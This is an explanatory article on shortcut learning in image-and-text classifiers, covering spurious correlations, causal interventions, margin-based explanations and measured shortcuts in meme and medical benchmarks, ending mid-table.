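# Shortcut learning from correlated concepts in multimodal classifiers, and counterfactual interventions as a remedy

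## What are concepts, shortcuts and causal effects in a classifier?

A multimodal classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a class to an input made of more than one kind of data, usually an image and a text. It might sort memes into offensive and harmless ones, or chest X-rays with their reports into abnormal and normal. Such a model can score well on test data while relying on a property that has little to do with its task, such as a background, a watermark or a phrase, because that property happened to accompany the right answer in the training examples. Researchers call this shortcut learning. One way to detect it is to change the suspect property, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the prediction changes. In principle, the same kind of intervention can also help repair the model.

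### From an image and a text to a probability

A typical image-and-text classifier begins with two encoders. The image encoder is a neural network that turns the pixels into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, layer by layer. The text encoder cuts the words into short pieces called tokens, then does the same with them. The vector at a given layer is the model's representation of the input at that layer. A single number in it may not correspond to anything a person could name.

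The model then combines the two vectors. The simplest design joins them end to end and passes the result through a few more layers. Other designs multiply the vectors entry by entry, or mix image regions and words repeatedly over many layers. After the vectors are combined, it is hard to attribute any one number to the image alone.

The last component, the classification head, computes one score per class from the joint vector, usually as a weighted sum. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. With a score of 2 for "abnormal" and 0 for "normal", the probability of "abnormal" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or about 0.88. Training adjusts the weights in all these components to raise the probability of the correct label on the training examples. These examples contain only inputs and labels,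 so they don't specify which property of the input should determine the label.

### Concepts, core features and the four groups

A concept here is a property that a person can name and that an input has or lacks, such as a snowy background, a swear word or a hospital marker on an X-ray. Some concepts are core features, which are relevant to the right answer by the definition of the task. For example, a cloudy patch in the lung is a core feature for detecting pneumonia. A hospital marker, the small metal token that staff lay on the film, is not a core feature because it has no effect on whether the patient is ill. If the marker is correlated with illness in the training data, that link is a spurious correlation. It becomes a shortcut when the classifier relies on it.

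Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates this with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. The water behind a bird is spurious when the task is to identify the kind of bird, but it is the core feature, and the bird is spurious, when the task is to classify habitats. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time near water) from those that come only from how the data were collected, as when one photographer signs all the waterbird pictures and none of the others.

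Now take an invented dataset of 1,000 chest X-rays with reports, half of them abnormal. A hospital marker appears on 90% of the abnormal films and on 10% of the normal ones. Label and concept together divide the films into four groups:

| | Marker | No marker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Normal | 50 | 450 | 500 |

Suppose a classifier responds only to the marker, labelling every marked film abnormal and every unmarked film normal. It is right on 450 + 450 = 900 films, an overall accuracy of 90%. It is wrong on all 50 abnormal films without a marker and all 50 normal films with one, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group it does worst, is 0%. New test films from the same hospitals would have the same proportions, so overall accuracy would again be about 90% and would give no sign of the problem.

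Real classifiers show the same pattern, though they fail less completely. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) formed groups the same way, one for each combination of label and suspect attribute. Their Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test images but 60.0% in its worst group. Text models show similar gaps. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained the language model BERT to recognise toxic online comments. They defined sixteen groups by toxicity and the demographic identity mentioned in the comment, and measured 92.59% accuracy on average but 58.97% in the worst group.

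Worst-group accuracy has practical limits because someone has to suspect the concept beforehand and label it, and the groups that matter most are inherently small. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that validation data had too few examples from these groups to choose reliably between models by worst-group accuracy.

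### Correlated, encoded, relied on

The counts in the table show that the marker correlates with the label in the data, which was true before any model was trained. Whether the trained model's representation encodes the marker is a separate question, and so is whether the classifier relies on it. People often assume that correlation implies encoding, or that encoding implies reliance.

A correlation between a pattern and a label is weak evidence that a classifier relies on the pattern. Correlation is often measured with the odds ratio. In the invented data, the odds of "abnormal" are 9 to 1 with a marker and 1 to 9 without, so the ratio is 81. Ravuru and Srivastava looked for patterns that correlate with labels in a text-only task, in which a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second,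 had an odds ratio of 10.01 with contradiction. To test for reliance, they had a language model rewrite sentences to remove each pattern while keeping the meaning. By their test, neither of the classifiers they studied, BERT and its relative RoBERTa, relied on the "always"/"never" pattern. BERT relied on three other contradiction patterns that RoBERTa did not, and since both had learned from the same data, the difference must come from the models.

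To find out what a representation encodes, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the vector while the main model stays frozen. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* applies this test to a model pretrained on X-rays and text. A simple probe on the model's second-to-last layer predicted sex, age and race more accurately than three experienced radiologists who judged the same 480 X-rays. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for analysing neural networks, points out that a vector can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

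Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in chest X-rays in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They took frozen image vectors, subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a patient attribute, and retrained a simple classifier of medical findings on what remained. They then recorded the drop in AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn positive case ranks above a randomly drawn negative one (0.5 is guessing). A probe recovered the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.942, yet removing sex lowered the classifier's AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUC by 0.018, the largest drop among 24 attributes.

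Kim and colleagues removed only the linear signal for each attribute, and a small neural network could still recover sex from the cleaned vectors with an AUC of 0.97. They also retrained the classifier after each removal, so a loss near zero shows that it could work without the attribute's linear signal, but not that the original classifier had ignored it. They call the measure associational rather than causal. In their data, the strength of the correlation between attribute and finding predicted the losses better than how well the attribute was encoded, and accounted for about half of their variation. A strong correlation is therefore a sensible reason to check for a shortcut, but it does not show that the classifier uses one.

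Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They trained many X-ray classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs and varied how strongly each one encoded the patient's age. Then they compared classifiers that encoded about the same amount of age information, so that a probe could estimate age to within roughly nine years. When the training data had no age difference between sick and healthy patients, error rates differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age. When the researchers had exaggerated the age difference, the disparity was 47%.

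If a classifier relies on a marker, its representation must encode that marker in some form, because a marker that had no effect on the representation could not change the output. A simple probe may not be able to detect that encoding.

### Seeing a marker and setting one

A classifier's reliance on a concept is causal. It is how much the prediction changes when the concept changes and all else stays fixed. Comparing the classifier's outputs on films with and without the marker gives a wrong estimate of this reliance.

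A classifier built to respond only to the clinical findings is clean with respect to the marker, meaning that it is known not to rely on it. If such a classifier always gets the findings right, it labels 450 of the 500 marked films abnormal (90%) and 50 of the 500 unmarked films abnormal (10%). The marker contributes nothing to this difference of 80 percentage points. If sicker patients tend to go to the hospital that marks its films, illness brings about both the marker and the clinical findings to which the classifier responds. A common cause like this is called a confounder, and the misleading association it produces is called confounding.

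An intervention avoids this problem by setting the concept instead of observing it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation do(C = c) means setting the concept C to the value c, whatever it would otherwise have been. Here one would add a marker to every film that lacks it and run the classifier on all 1,000, then remove the marker from every film and run it again. The clean classifier labels 500 films abnormal both times, so the marker's effect is zero. The marker-only classifier labels all 1,000 abnormal in the first run and none in the second.

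*Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) explains the difference with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is on may infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained. Someone who has just turned it on may infer nothing of the sort, because the act has cut the usual link from the season to the sprinkler. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives the extreme case in numbers. A hidden cause takes the value 1 with probability p, and two variables X and Y both copy it. Then

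P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = p.

Observing X reveals Y completely, and setting X does nothing to Y at all.

The causal concept effect is the average treatment effect from medicine, with the concept in place of the treatment and the classifier's output in place of the outcome. The average treatment effect is the difference between a patient's outcome with the treatment and without it, averaged over patients. A doctor can observe only one of these outcomes for each patient, which is why randomised trials exist. With a classifier, we can observe both outputs by running the same film through it with and without the marker, but it is still difficult to produce a second film that differs only in the marker.

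A third classifier shows why the effect is worth measuring even when accuracy looks perfect. Its probability of "abnormal" is 0.6 × F + 0.4 × M, where F is 1 if the clinical findings are abnormal and 0 otherwise, and M is 1 if the marker is present and 0 otherwise. It predicts "abnormal" when this probability is above 0.5.

| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Mean output on marked films minus unmarked films | Mean change in output from setting the marker |
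|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings only | 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Findings and marker | 100% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Marker only | 90% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Comparing marked with unmarked films barely distinguishes the three classifiers. Worst-group accuracy reveals the marker-only classifier's reliance on the marker but not the mixed classifier's, which causes no errors as long as the findings are clear. If blurring an abnormal film reduces the value of its findings from 1 to 0.8, the mixed classifier outputs 0.88 with a marker but 0.48 without one, which is a wrong answer.

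### Where the terms come from

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups under one term failures that researchers had been studying separately as dataset bias, learning under covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioner's face.) The paper demonstrates shortcut learning with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned to use location where a person would have used shape.

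Geirhos and colleagues therefore defined a shortcut by its results, as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, identify two other traditions. One calls a feature a shortcut if its link with the label is not causal, and the other does so if tiny adversarial changes to the input can disrupt the feature. The mixed classifier above would pass a test on films with the marker pattern reversed, so by that test it has no shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, but it does have one if a shortcut is defined by what the classifier relies on.

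*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026), a paper on choosing optimisation algorithms, uses a stricter definition. A feature is spurious if, during training, it carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks, and during deployment it carries no such information. Under this definition, the marker would not be spurious in a dataset where the clinical findings always determine the diagnosis, but it would be if some of the films were ambiguous, as some real films are.

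"Confounder" is the most confusing term. Delzer and Bender, like many in machine learning, use it for the misleading feature itself, such as a watermark. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends keeping it for the causal meaning, a common cause. Under that definition, the confounder in the X-ray example is the patient's illness, and the marker is a spuriously correlated concept that may or may not have become a shortcut.

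## Why does a classifier learn a correlated concept that it does not need?

Relying on a correlated concept makes statistical sense when some X-rays are too ambiguous to classify from the clinical findings alone. It is harder to explain why a classifier would use the hospital marker when the findings are enough to classify every training X-ray correctly. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a case of this kind, in which networks are trained to identify people's hair colour in photographs. Standard training produces networks that depend on other features, even though the hair alone determines the answer.

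A classifier learns a correlated concept that it does not need partly because examples continue to influence training after the classifier gets them right. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so it keeps falling as that probability approaches 1. Many different rules may fit the training labels perfectly, and this loss favours some of them over others.

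### Why using the concept can widen the margin

Suppose the representation of an X-ray has only two numbers. The core value measures the clinical findings, from strongly normal (negative) to strongly abnormal (positive). The concept value is +1 if the film has a marker and −1 if it doesn't. A linear classifier computes the score

*w*₁ × core + *w*₂ × concept

and predicts "abnormal" when the score is above zero. The points with a score of exactly zero form a straight line, the decision boundary. The margin of a correctly classified point is its distance from that line, which equals the size of its score divided by √(*w*₁² + *w*₂²). The margin of the whole classifier is the smallest margin of any training point.

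In the majority of films below, marker and label agree. In the minority they disagree, but the findings are also much clearer.

| Training point | Core | Concept | Margin with weights (1, 0) | Margin with weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, abnormal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Majority, normal | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Minority, abnormal | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Minority, normal | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

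Both classifiers label every point correctly. The core-only classifier has a margin of 1, while equal weights give every point a margin of 1.41, since (1 + 1)/√2 and (3 − 1)/√2 both equal 1.41. No other line has a larger margin, because the two majority points are 2.83 apart and a line between them can't be more than 1.41 away from both. The maximum-margin classifier therefore gives the marker as much weight as the findings.

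Suppose a new film has a core value of 0.5 and no marker. The patient is mildly ill, and the core-only classifier correctly predicts "abnormal". The equal-weights classifier computes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and predicts "normal". Its perfect training accuracy did not reveal this weakness, because every unmarked abnormal film in training had very clear findings.

### The general result

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove a general version of this for the classifier of the main task. They assume that:

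- the encoder is frozen, so training changes only a linear classifier on top of it;
- the representation is disentangled, meaning that some of its numbers depend on the core feature and others on the concept, with no mixing;
- the core numbers alone can separate the two classes perfectly;
- on the margin points of the best core-only classifier, which are the training points closest to its boundary, the concept numbers can also separate the classes.

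By the lemma, if the representation is centred on zero, the maximum-margin classifier gives the concept a non-zero weight. The concept needs to predict the label only on those closest points.

The proof starts from the best core-only classifier and shifts a little of its weight to the concept. It multiplies the core weights by a number α just below 1 and gives the concept √(1 − α²) times the original weight length, which keeps the total length the same. In the example, α = 0.99 reduces the core feature's weight by 1% and gives the concept a weight of 0.14. The majority points move from a margin of 1 to 0.99 + 0.14 = 1.13. The minority points drop from 3 to 2.83, which is still above 1.13. In general, √(1 − α²) is much larger than 1 − α when α is close to 1, so the points nearest the boundary gain more than they lose. All the other points start farther from the boundary, and a small enough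 shift keeps their margins above the original minimum. The core-only classifier therefore can't have the maximum margin.

The lemma shows that the concept's weight isn't zero, but it doesn't say how large it is. A classifier could satisfy it with a weight too small to change any prediction. (Kumar and colleagues prove the same result for probes, which causes trouble for methods of concept removal.)

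### When the correlation does no harm

The assumption about margin points fails if the minority points in the example move from ±3 to ±1. All four points are then equally close to the core-only boundary, and the marker matches the label on only two of them. Any weight on the marker brings one pair closer to the boundary, so the maximum-margin classifier gives the marker no weight.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses this four-point arrangement to show that correlation alone isn't enough to make a classifier use the marker. The result would be the same even if the marker agreed with the label on 99% of films, because extra copies of a point don't change any distances. Kumar and colleagues also prove a converse for a core feature that is a single number: the maximum-margin classifier uses the concept only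 if the concept separates the classes on the margin points.

One possible reason that real minority examples are further from the boundary is that there are fewer of them. A set of 450 marked abnormal films probably includes a few borderline cases, while a set of 50 unmarked ones may include none. Nagarajan and colleagues found a matching pattern in images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. A linear classifier needed larger weights when it had to separate more training examples with a score of at least 1. Using the concept for the majority and the core feature for a small minority then takes less total weight than using the core feature for everyone. They did not explain why the weights grow with the number of examples, but suspect that larger samples contain more hard cases.

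A classifier can memorise the minority of examples in which the concept disagrees with the label, even if they aren't especially clear. Puli and colleagues simulated data with a core value that always equalled the label, a concept that agreed with it 90% of the time and was ten times as large, and 298 columns of random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples. It reached 100% accuracy in training, but less than 40% on test data in which the concept agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The classifier had used the concept for the majority and the noise for the exceptions, and the noise didn't help with new examples. It had only 300 parameters, so this shortcut didn't come from having more parameters than training examples, which people often blame for shortcuts.

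### Does the argument survive realistic training?

Cross-entropy training reaches the maximum-margin solution only in the limit of infinite time, and only if a linear rule separates the data. Real training stops much earlier, which can increase reliance on the concept. Nagarajan and colleagues show that gradient descent learns the concept even in the harmless four-point case. Early on, all examples have about the same loss, so the first steps follow the average correlation. With 90% agreement, the concept gains 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 units of weight for every unit the core feature gains. Later steps correct this very slowly because the loss on every example is already small. For the closely related exponential loss, the concept's weight levels off at about 1.1 while the core weight grows like the logarithm of training time. Reaching a core weight twenty times the concept's therefore takes about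 59,000 times as long as reaching one ten times the concept's.

They tested this effect in neural networks by duplicating the majority images until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Copying doesn't change the distances, so by the margin argument, it should make no difference. But the networks became more vulnerable to changes in the concept.

A preference for large margins isn't the only cause either. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analyse linear networks trained with squared error, which penalises scores that are too high as well as too low. They split the network's output into patterns that are learned at different speeds. The remaining error in a pattern shrinks as *e*^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, *t* is time and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If most examples form large clusters around the concept, its pattern has a large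 λ and the network learns it first. If examples also vary within each cluster, the concept keeps more influence after training. Adding a penalty on large scores did not move the decision boundary.

This partly conflicts with Puli and colleagues' recommendation to train for equal margins on all examples. They prove that an equal-margin linear classifier uses only the core feature in their simulated data, but the proof assumes that the core feature is exactly +1 or −1 in every example. In the X-ray example above, where the findings vary in strength, the equal-margin classifier is the one that uses the marker.

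The assumptions about the representation are more doubtful. In a multimodal classifier, training usually changes the encoders too, and the joint vector mixes everything together. A deep network might learn to strengthen the core feature until the concept is no longer worth using, or it might do the reverse. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which set negative values to zero, has an unavoidable shortcut bias in a setting where a linear network has none. But when Kumar and colleagues trained an ordinary text classifier to detect number words in sentences whose length correlated with the label, it did as well on the minority examples as a clean classifier. A network trained on coloured bars (described in a later section) also ignored a correlated colour. The lemma is best read as showing that shortcuts can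 arise without improving accuracy. It can't be used to predict whether a particular deep network will have one.

### How reliable and how visible the cue is

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied a concept's reliability by laying one of ten textures over photographs from ten classes and controlling how often the texture matched the class. In one experiment, they froze seven kinds of image representation, trained only a simple classifier on top, and tested it on images whose texture belonged to the wrong class.

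| Texture matches class in training | Accuracy with the same match rate | Accuracy with conflicting texture | Predictions that follow the conflicting texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

Most of the loss of accuracy comes in the last step, when the exceptions disappear. A more visible texture also made the problem worse. With a perfectly reliable texture, accuracy on conflicting images was 28.2% for a faint overlay and 7.8% for a strong one. Degrading the training images did not help as long as the texture still predicted the class. One vision model scored about 89% on matched images whether it was trained on ordinary images with a 50% reliable texture or on degraded images with a 100% reliable one. On conflicting images, however, its accuracy was 72.5% with the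 ordinary training images and 3.7% with the degraded ones. Poor learning in general can't explain that gap, because accuracy on matched images was about the same.

The frozen experiment does not show when during training the cue has to be reliable. To test this, Park and colleagues trained two whole networks, first with textures of varying reliability and then with highly predictive ones. After the first phase, accuracy on conflicting images was 30.5% if the texture had matched at chance and 8.8% if it had matched 75% of the time. A single pass through the shortcut-rich data cut these figures to 4.7% and 0.2%, and after 48 passes both were zero. Learning the core feature early therefore gave little lasting protection. These textures were artificial, and natural concepts may be harder to learn.

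### Competition between features

Li and colleagues model training as an evolutionary game, a mathematical description of how strategies spread through a population. The players are training examples. Each example's gradient is the direction in which it would change the network's weights, and its strategy is whether that gradient mainly trains a part of the network that detects the core feature or a part that detects the shortcut. An example's payoff is how much its own loss drops after an update, and strategies with higher payoffs spread.

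At the start of training, an example scores 1 if the update trains the same part as its own gradient does. If they differ, a core example scores −γ and a shortcut example scores γ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures interference between the two parts. The core strategy then scores higher only if more than (1 + γ)/2 of the population follows it, or 75% when γ is 0.5. The population is stable when all examples follow the core feature or all follow the shortcut. But if examples occasionally switch at random, the population ends up in whichever of these states is harder to leave. Under the paper's conditions, that is the shortcut when every update uses the whole dataset. With small random batches it can be the core feature, because some batches will by chance contain mostly core examples.

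To measure the outcome, Li and colleagues compare pairs of inputs. For the X-rays, let *S*(marker) be the average of

(1 if the predictions match, otherwise 0) − (1 if the labels match, otherwise 0)

over pairs that differ in the marker but have the same findings. *S*(findings) is the same average over pairs that differ in the findings but not in the marker. The shortcut bias is [*S*(findings) − *S*(marker)]/2. A marker-only classifier has *S*(marker) = −1 and *S*(findings) = 1, so its bias is 1. A findings-only classifier has a bias of 0. So does the mixed classifier from the previous section, even though setting the marker changes its output by 0.40, because the measure counts only predicted classes. The definition is also very broad. It implies that any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut, since the proof can use the classifier's own predictions as the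 feature. Nobody need be able to name such a feature.

In the experiments with coloured digits, colour accounted for 25.4% of the variation between images and the digit class for 16.6%, and the network learned colour first. Smaller batches reduced the measured bias, and adding noise to the images increased it. After training on the whole dataset at once, the examples' gradients still grouped by colour, whereas with batches of 128 they grouped by digit. The batch-size results support the theory's prediction, but the theory assumes that the network has two separate parts with a fixed amount of interference between them. The evidence for separate parts comes from one small network, in which three neurons carried the digit and one carried the colour.

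### When concept and label always coincide

These accounts assume some exceptions to the correlation. If we remove the minority points from the X-ray example, only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) remain. A classifier can then fit the labels perfectly using the findings alone, the marker alone, or any mixture of the two with positive weights. The labels therefore underspecify the classifier, and more films of the same kind wouldn't help.

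Factors other than the labels, such as feature scale and architecture, then determine what the classifier learns. If the marker had values of ±10 instead of ±1, the maximum-margin classifier would give it ten times the weight of the findings. When Park and colleagues pretrained two small networks on digits whose texture always matched the label, one scored 3.2% on images where the two conflicted, and the other, which used an attention mechanism, scored 48.0%.

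Reweighting can't repair such a classifier, because the training set contains no exceptions to reweight. A repair requires new data, such as newly collected exceptions or the counterfactual inputs that a later section examines. An intervention can still measure how much the classifier relies on the marker, even if training included no unmarked abnormal films.

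## What shortcuts do classifiers of images and text take?

A classifier of images and text can take a shortcut from the text alone, the image alone, or a pairing of the two, such as a certain word over a certain kind of picture. The largest effects researchers have measured on real tasks come from text. But using the text isn't always a mistake, since a caption can be hateful whatever picture is behind it, and a patient's history is relevant to a diagnosis. Text becomes a shortcut when the right answer depends on the image but the classifier doesn't use it.

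### Memes designed to need both modalities

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset of 10,000 memes, designed so that neither the words nor the picture alone would be enough to tell whether a meme is hateful. For example, the words "love the way you smell today" are friendly over a picture of roses but insulting over a picture of a skunk.

They started from more than a million images posted in public social media groups and filtered them down to 162,000 distinct memes. Annotators threw out memes with slurs, because a slur makes a meme hateful whatever the picture shows. They rebuilt suitable memes with licensed stock photographs that preserved the meaning, and each new meme then got a rating for hatefulness. For the hateful ones, annotators looked for benign confounders, which are minimal replacements of the image or the text that make the meme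 harmless. (These are counterfactual inputs, not confounders in the causal sense.)

A benign image confounder keeps the meme's text but replaces the picture, for example swapping the skunk for roses. A text-only classifier receives the same input for both memes, so it must misclassify one of them. A benign text confounder keeps the skunk but changes the words to "skunks have a very particular smell", so an image-only classifier must also misclassify one of the two memes. Text confounders don't block text-only shortcuts, because the harmless text may contain different words from the hateful original, and a classifier can learn to rely on those words.

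| Type of meme | Share of test set | Label | Shortcut it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful through image and text together | 40% | Hateful | None by itself |
| Hateful through one modality | 10% | Hateful | None |
| Benign image confounder | 20% | Not hateful | Text only |
| Benign text confounder | 20% | Not hateful | Image only |
| Random harmless meme | 10% | Not hateful | None |

If the hateful original of every image confounder is also in the test set, a text-only classifier can reach at most 80% accuracy, so the design limits the shortcut without removing it. A text-only BERT model reached 62.8%, where guessing gives 50%. Image-only models reached 52 to 53%, the best model using both modalities reached 69.5%, and trained annotators reached 84.7%. The text-only model therefore achieved about two thirds of the best model's gain over guessing. Some of that gain is legitimate, because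 almost all the memes that were hateful through one modality alone were hateful through their text.

### What carries over from one meme dataset to another

A shortcut that works in one dataset may fail in another. In *Text or Image?*, Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024) trained meme classifiers on one of three datasets and tested them on all three: Hateful Memes, HarMeme (about Covid-19 and US elections) and MAMI (about misogyny). They also trained text-only classifiers on about 107,000 posts from nine collections of online hate speech, none of them memes, and tested these classifiers on only the words of each meme.

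The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and harmless classes. F1 combines the share of the classifier's detections of a class that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. For models trained on another meme dataset, the table gives the better score from the two possible training sets.

| Classifier and training data | HarMeme | MAMI | Hateful Memes |
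|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT (image and text), same dataset | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| VisualBERT, another meme dataset | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| UNITER (image and text), another meme dataset | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| BERT (text only), online posts | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Outside their own dataset, the multimodal models did little better than a text-only model. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that these classifiers generalise only through the text, and that what they learn from images is specific to the training set. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of modality, because the text-only model also had a larger and more varied training set, which could have helped it transfer.

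Two further tests on a third multimodal model support the conclusion. An attribution method (explained in a later section) assigned an average of 83% of the model's predictions to the text. The researchers also took 100 hateful memes about famous people and made benign confounders for them, for example by replacing Adolf Hitler with Anne Frank. A classifier trained on Hateful Memes scored 0.75 when the text had changed and 0.43 when only the picture had, because it often still labeled a meme hateful after a new picture had made the old text harmless. The scores were much closer after training on HarMeme, at 0.45 and 0.42, so the imbalance depends on the training data as well as on the model.

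### Single words that decide the label

Some of these text shortcuts rely on a single word. Kumari, Sinha and Ekbal (2024), in *Unintended Bias Detection and Mitigation in Misogynous Memes*, show a harmless meme that a classifier labelled misogynous. When they replaced "dishwasher" with "pot", the prediction changed. They call words like "dishwasher" identity terms, and they count "kitchen" and "sandwich" as well as "woman" and "girl".

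Word counts from the MAMI training set suggest how the shortcut formed. "Dishwasher" makes up 0.14% of all words in the set and 0.28% of those in misogynous memes. Half of the memes are misogynous, so if both halves contain about the same amount of text, nearly every use of the word is in a misogynous meme, and the classifier has almost no exceptions to learn from. "Kitchen" is only weakly correlated with misogyny, making up 0.39% of all words and 0.44% of those in misogynous memes, yet Kumari and colleagues found a harmless meme in which the classifier associated "woman" and "kitchen" with misogyny.

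To measure the problem beyond single examples, they compare false positive rates, the share of harmless memes that the classifier labels misogynous. For a list of identity terms *t*, they calculate

sum over *t* of |FPR − FPR*ₜ*|,

where FPR is the rate on all test memes and FPR*ₜ* is the rate on memes containing the term. If a classifier wrongly flags 10% of all harmless memes but 60% of those with "dishwasher", that word adds 50 percentage points. A high total shows that errors cluster around certain words. It doesn't show that the words cause the errors, since memes about dishwashers may also have similar pictures or jokes. The replacement of "dishwasher" with "pot" is better evidence of reliance, but it is one example, and the researchers chose their terms partly by looking for words that contributed to false positives.

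### Questions that give away the answer

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image, and the question alone often narrows down the answer. Suppose "tennis" is the right answer to 70% of the training questions that begin "What sport". A model that always answers "tennis" will be right 70% of the time on new questions with the same frequencies, without using the image. Researchers call such learned associations between questions and answers language priors. They were already a known problem when Kiela and colleagues built the Hateful Memes dataset, and the team cites the surprisingly good results of simple question-answering models as a reason for building it.

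Researchers exposed these priors by changing the answer frequencies between training and test. The best-known example, VQA-CP ("changing priors", 2018), rearranged an existing dataset to do this. If "tennis" is right for only 10% of the test questions, the accuracy of the model that always gives this answer falls from 70% to 10%, while a model that recognises the sport should lose none. Leading models of the time lost much of their accuracy. However, a model can also do well on such a test by avoiding whatever answer was common in training, which doesn't require the image either. Another approach pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers, on the same principle as benign image confounders.

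Newer models still have language priors. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions from six medical datasets with parts of the input left out. The figures are averages over 13 configurations of open models.

| Text provided | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options only | 29.7% | 43.8% |
| Question and answer options | 54.0% | 62.6% |

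The image adds 14.1 percentage points to accuracy when the question is missing but only 8.7 when it is present, so the two provide some of the same information. Part of this overlap is medically legitimate, because the question may describe symptoms that point to the diagnosis. Relying on the form of the answer options has no such medical justification. In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. Wang and colleagues had a language model edit the options to remove this difference while keeping the medical content, and accuracy fell by 6.6 points. The models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.9 points less often, although the edits may also have made the edited options more plausible.

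Balancing a dataset helps only partly. *NeuroQA* (2026), a set of questions about brain scans, has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers and spreads correct multiple-choice answers evenly over the positions. Text-only accuracy was still 49.4%, against 39.5% for guessing, which was the smallest gap among the medical benchmarks it compared. Clinicians who saw the scans averaged 48.9% on a sample of 100 questions. Wang and colleagues assembled 1,000 questions on which text-only accuracy was 5.2%. That is far below guessing, which suggests that they selected questions whose text misleads these models. With the full input, the models scored only 26.6%.

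A low score without the image can also be a good sign. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), clinicians picked 175 questions that should be impossible to answer without the image. Models still beat the 20% guessing rate when the image was removed, except for GPT-4o, which scored 3.4% because it mostly refused to answer.

### When medical text and image disagree

Researchers can test which modality determines a model's diagnosis by making the image and text conflict. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, took 1,000 chest X-rays with accompanying text, half of them abnormal, and asked eight models whether each was normal. They then replaced either the text or the image with that of a patient with the opposite label, and scored each answer against the label of the part they had kept.

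| Model | Original pair | Opposite text | Opposite image | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

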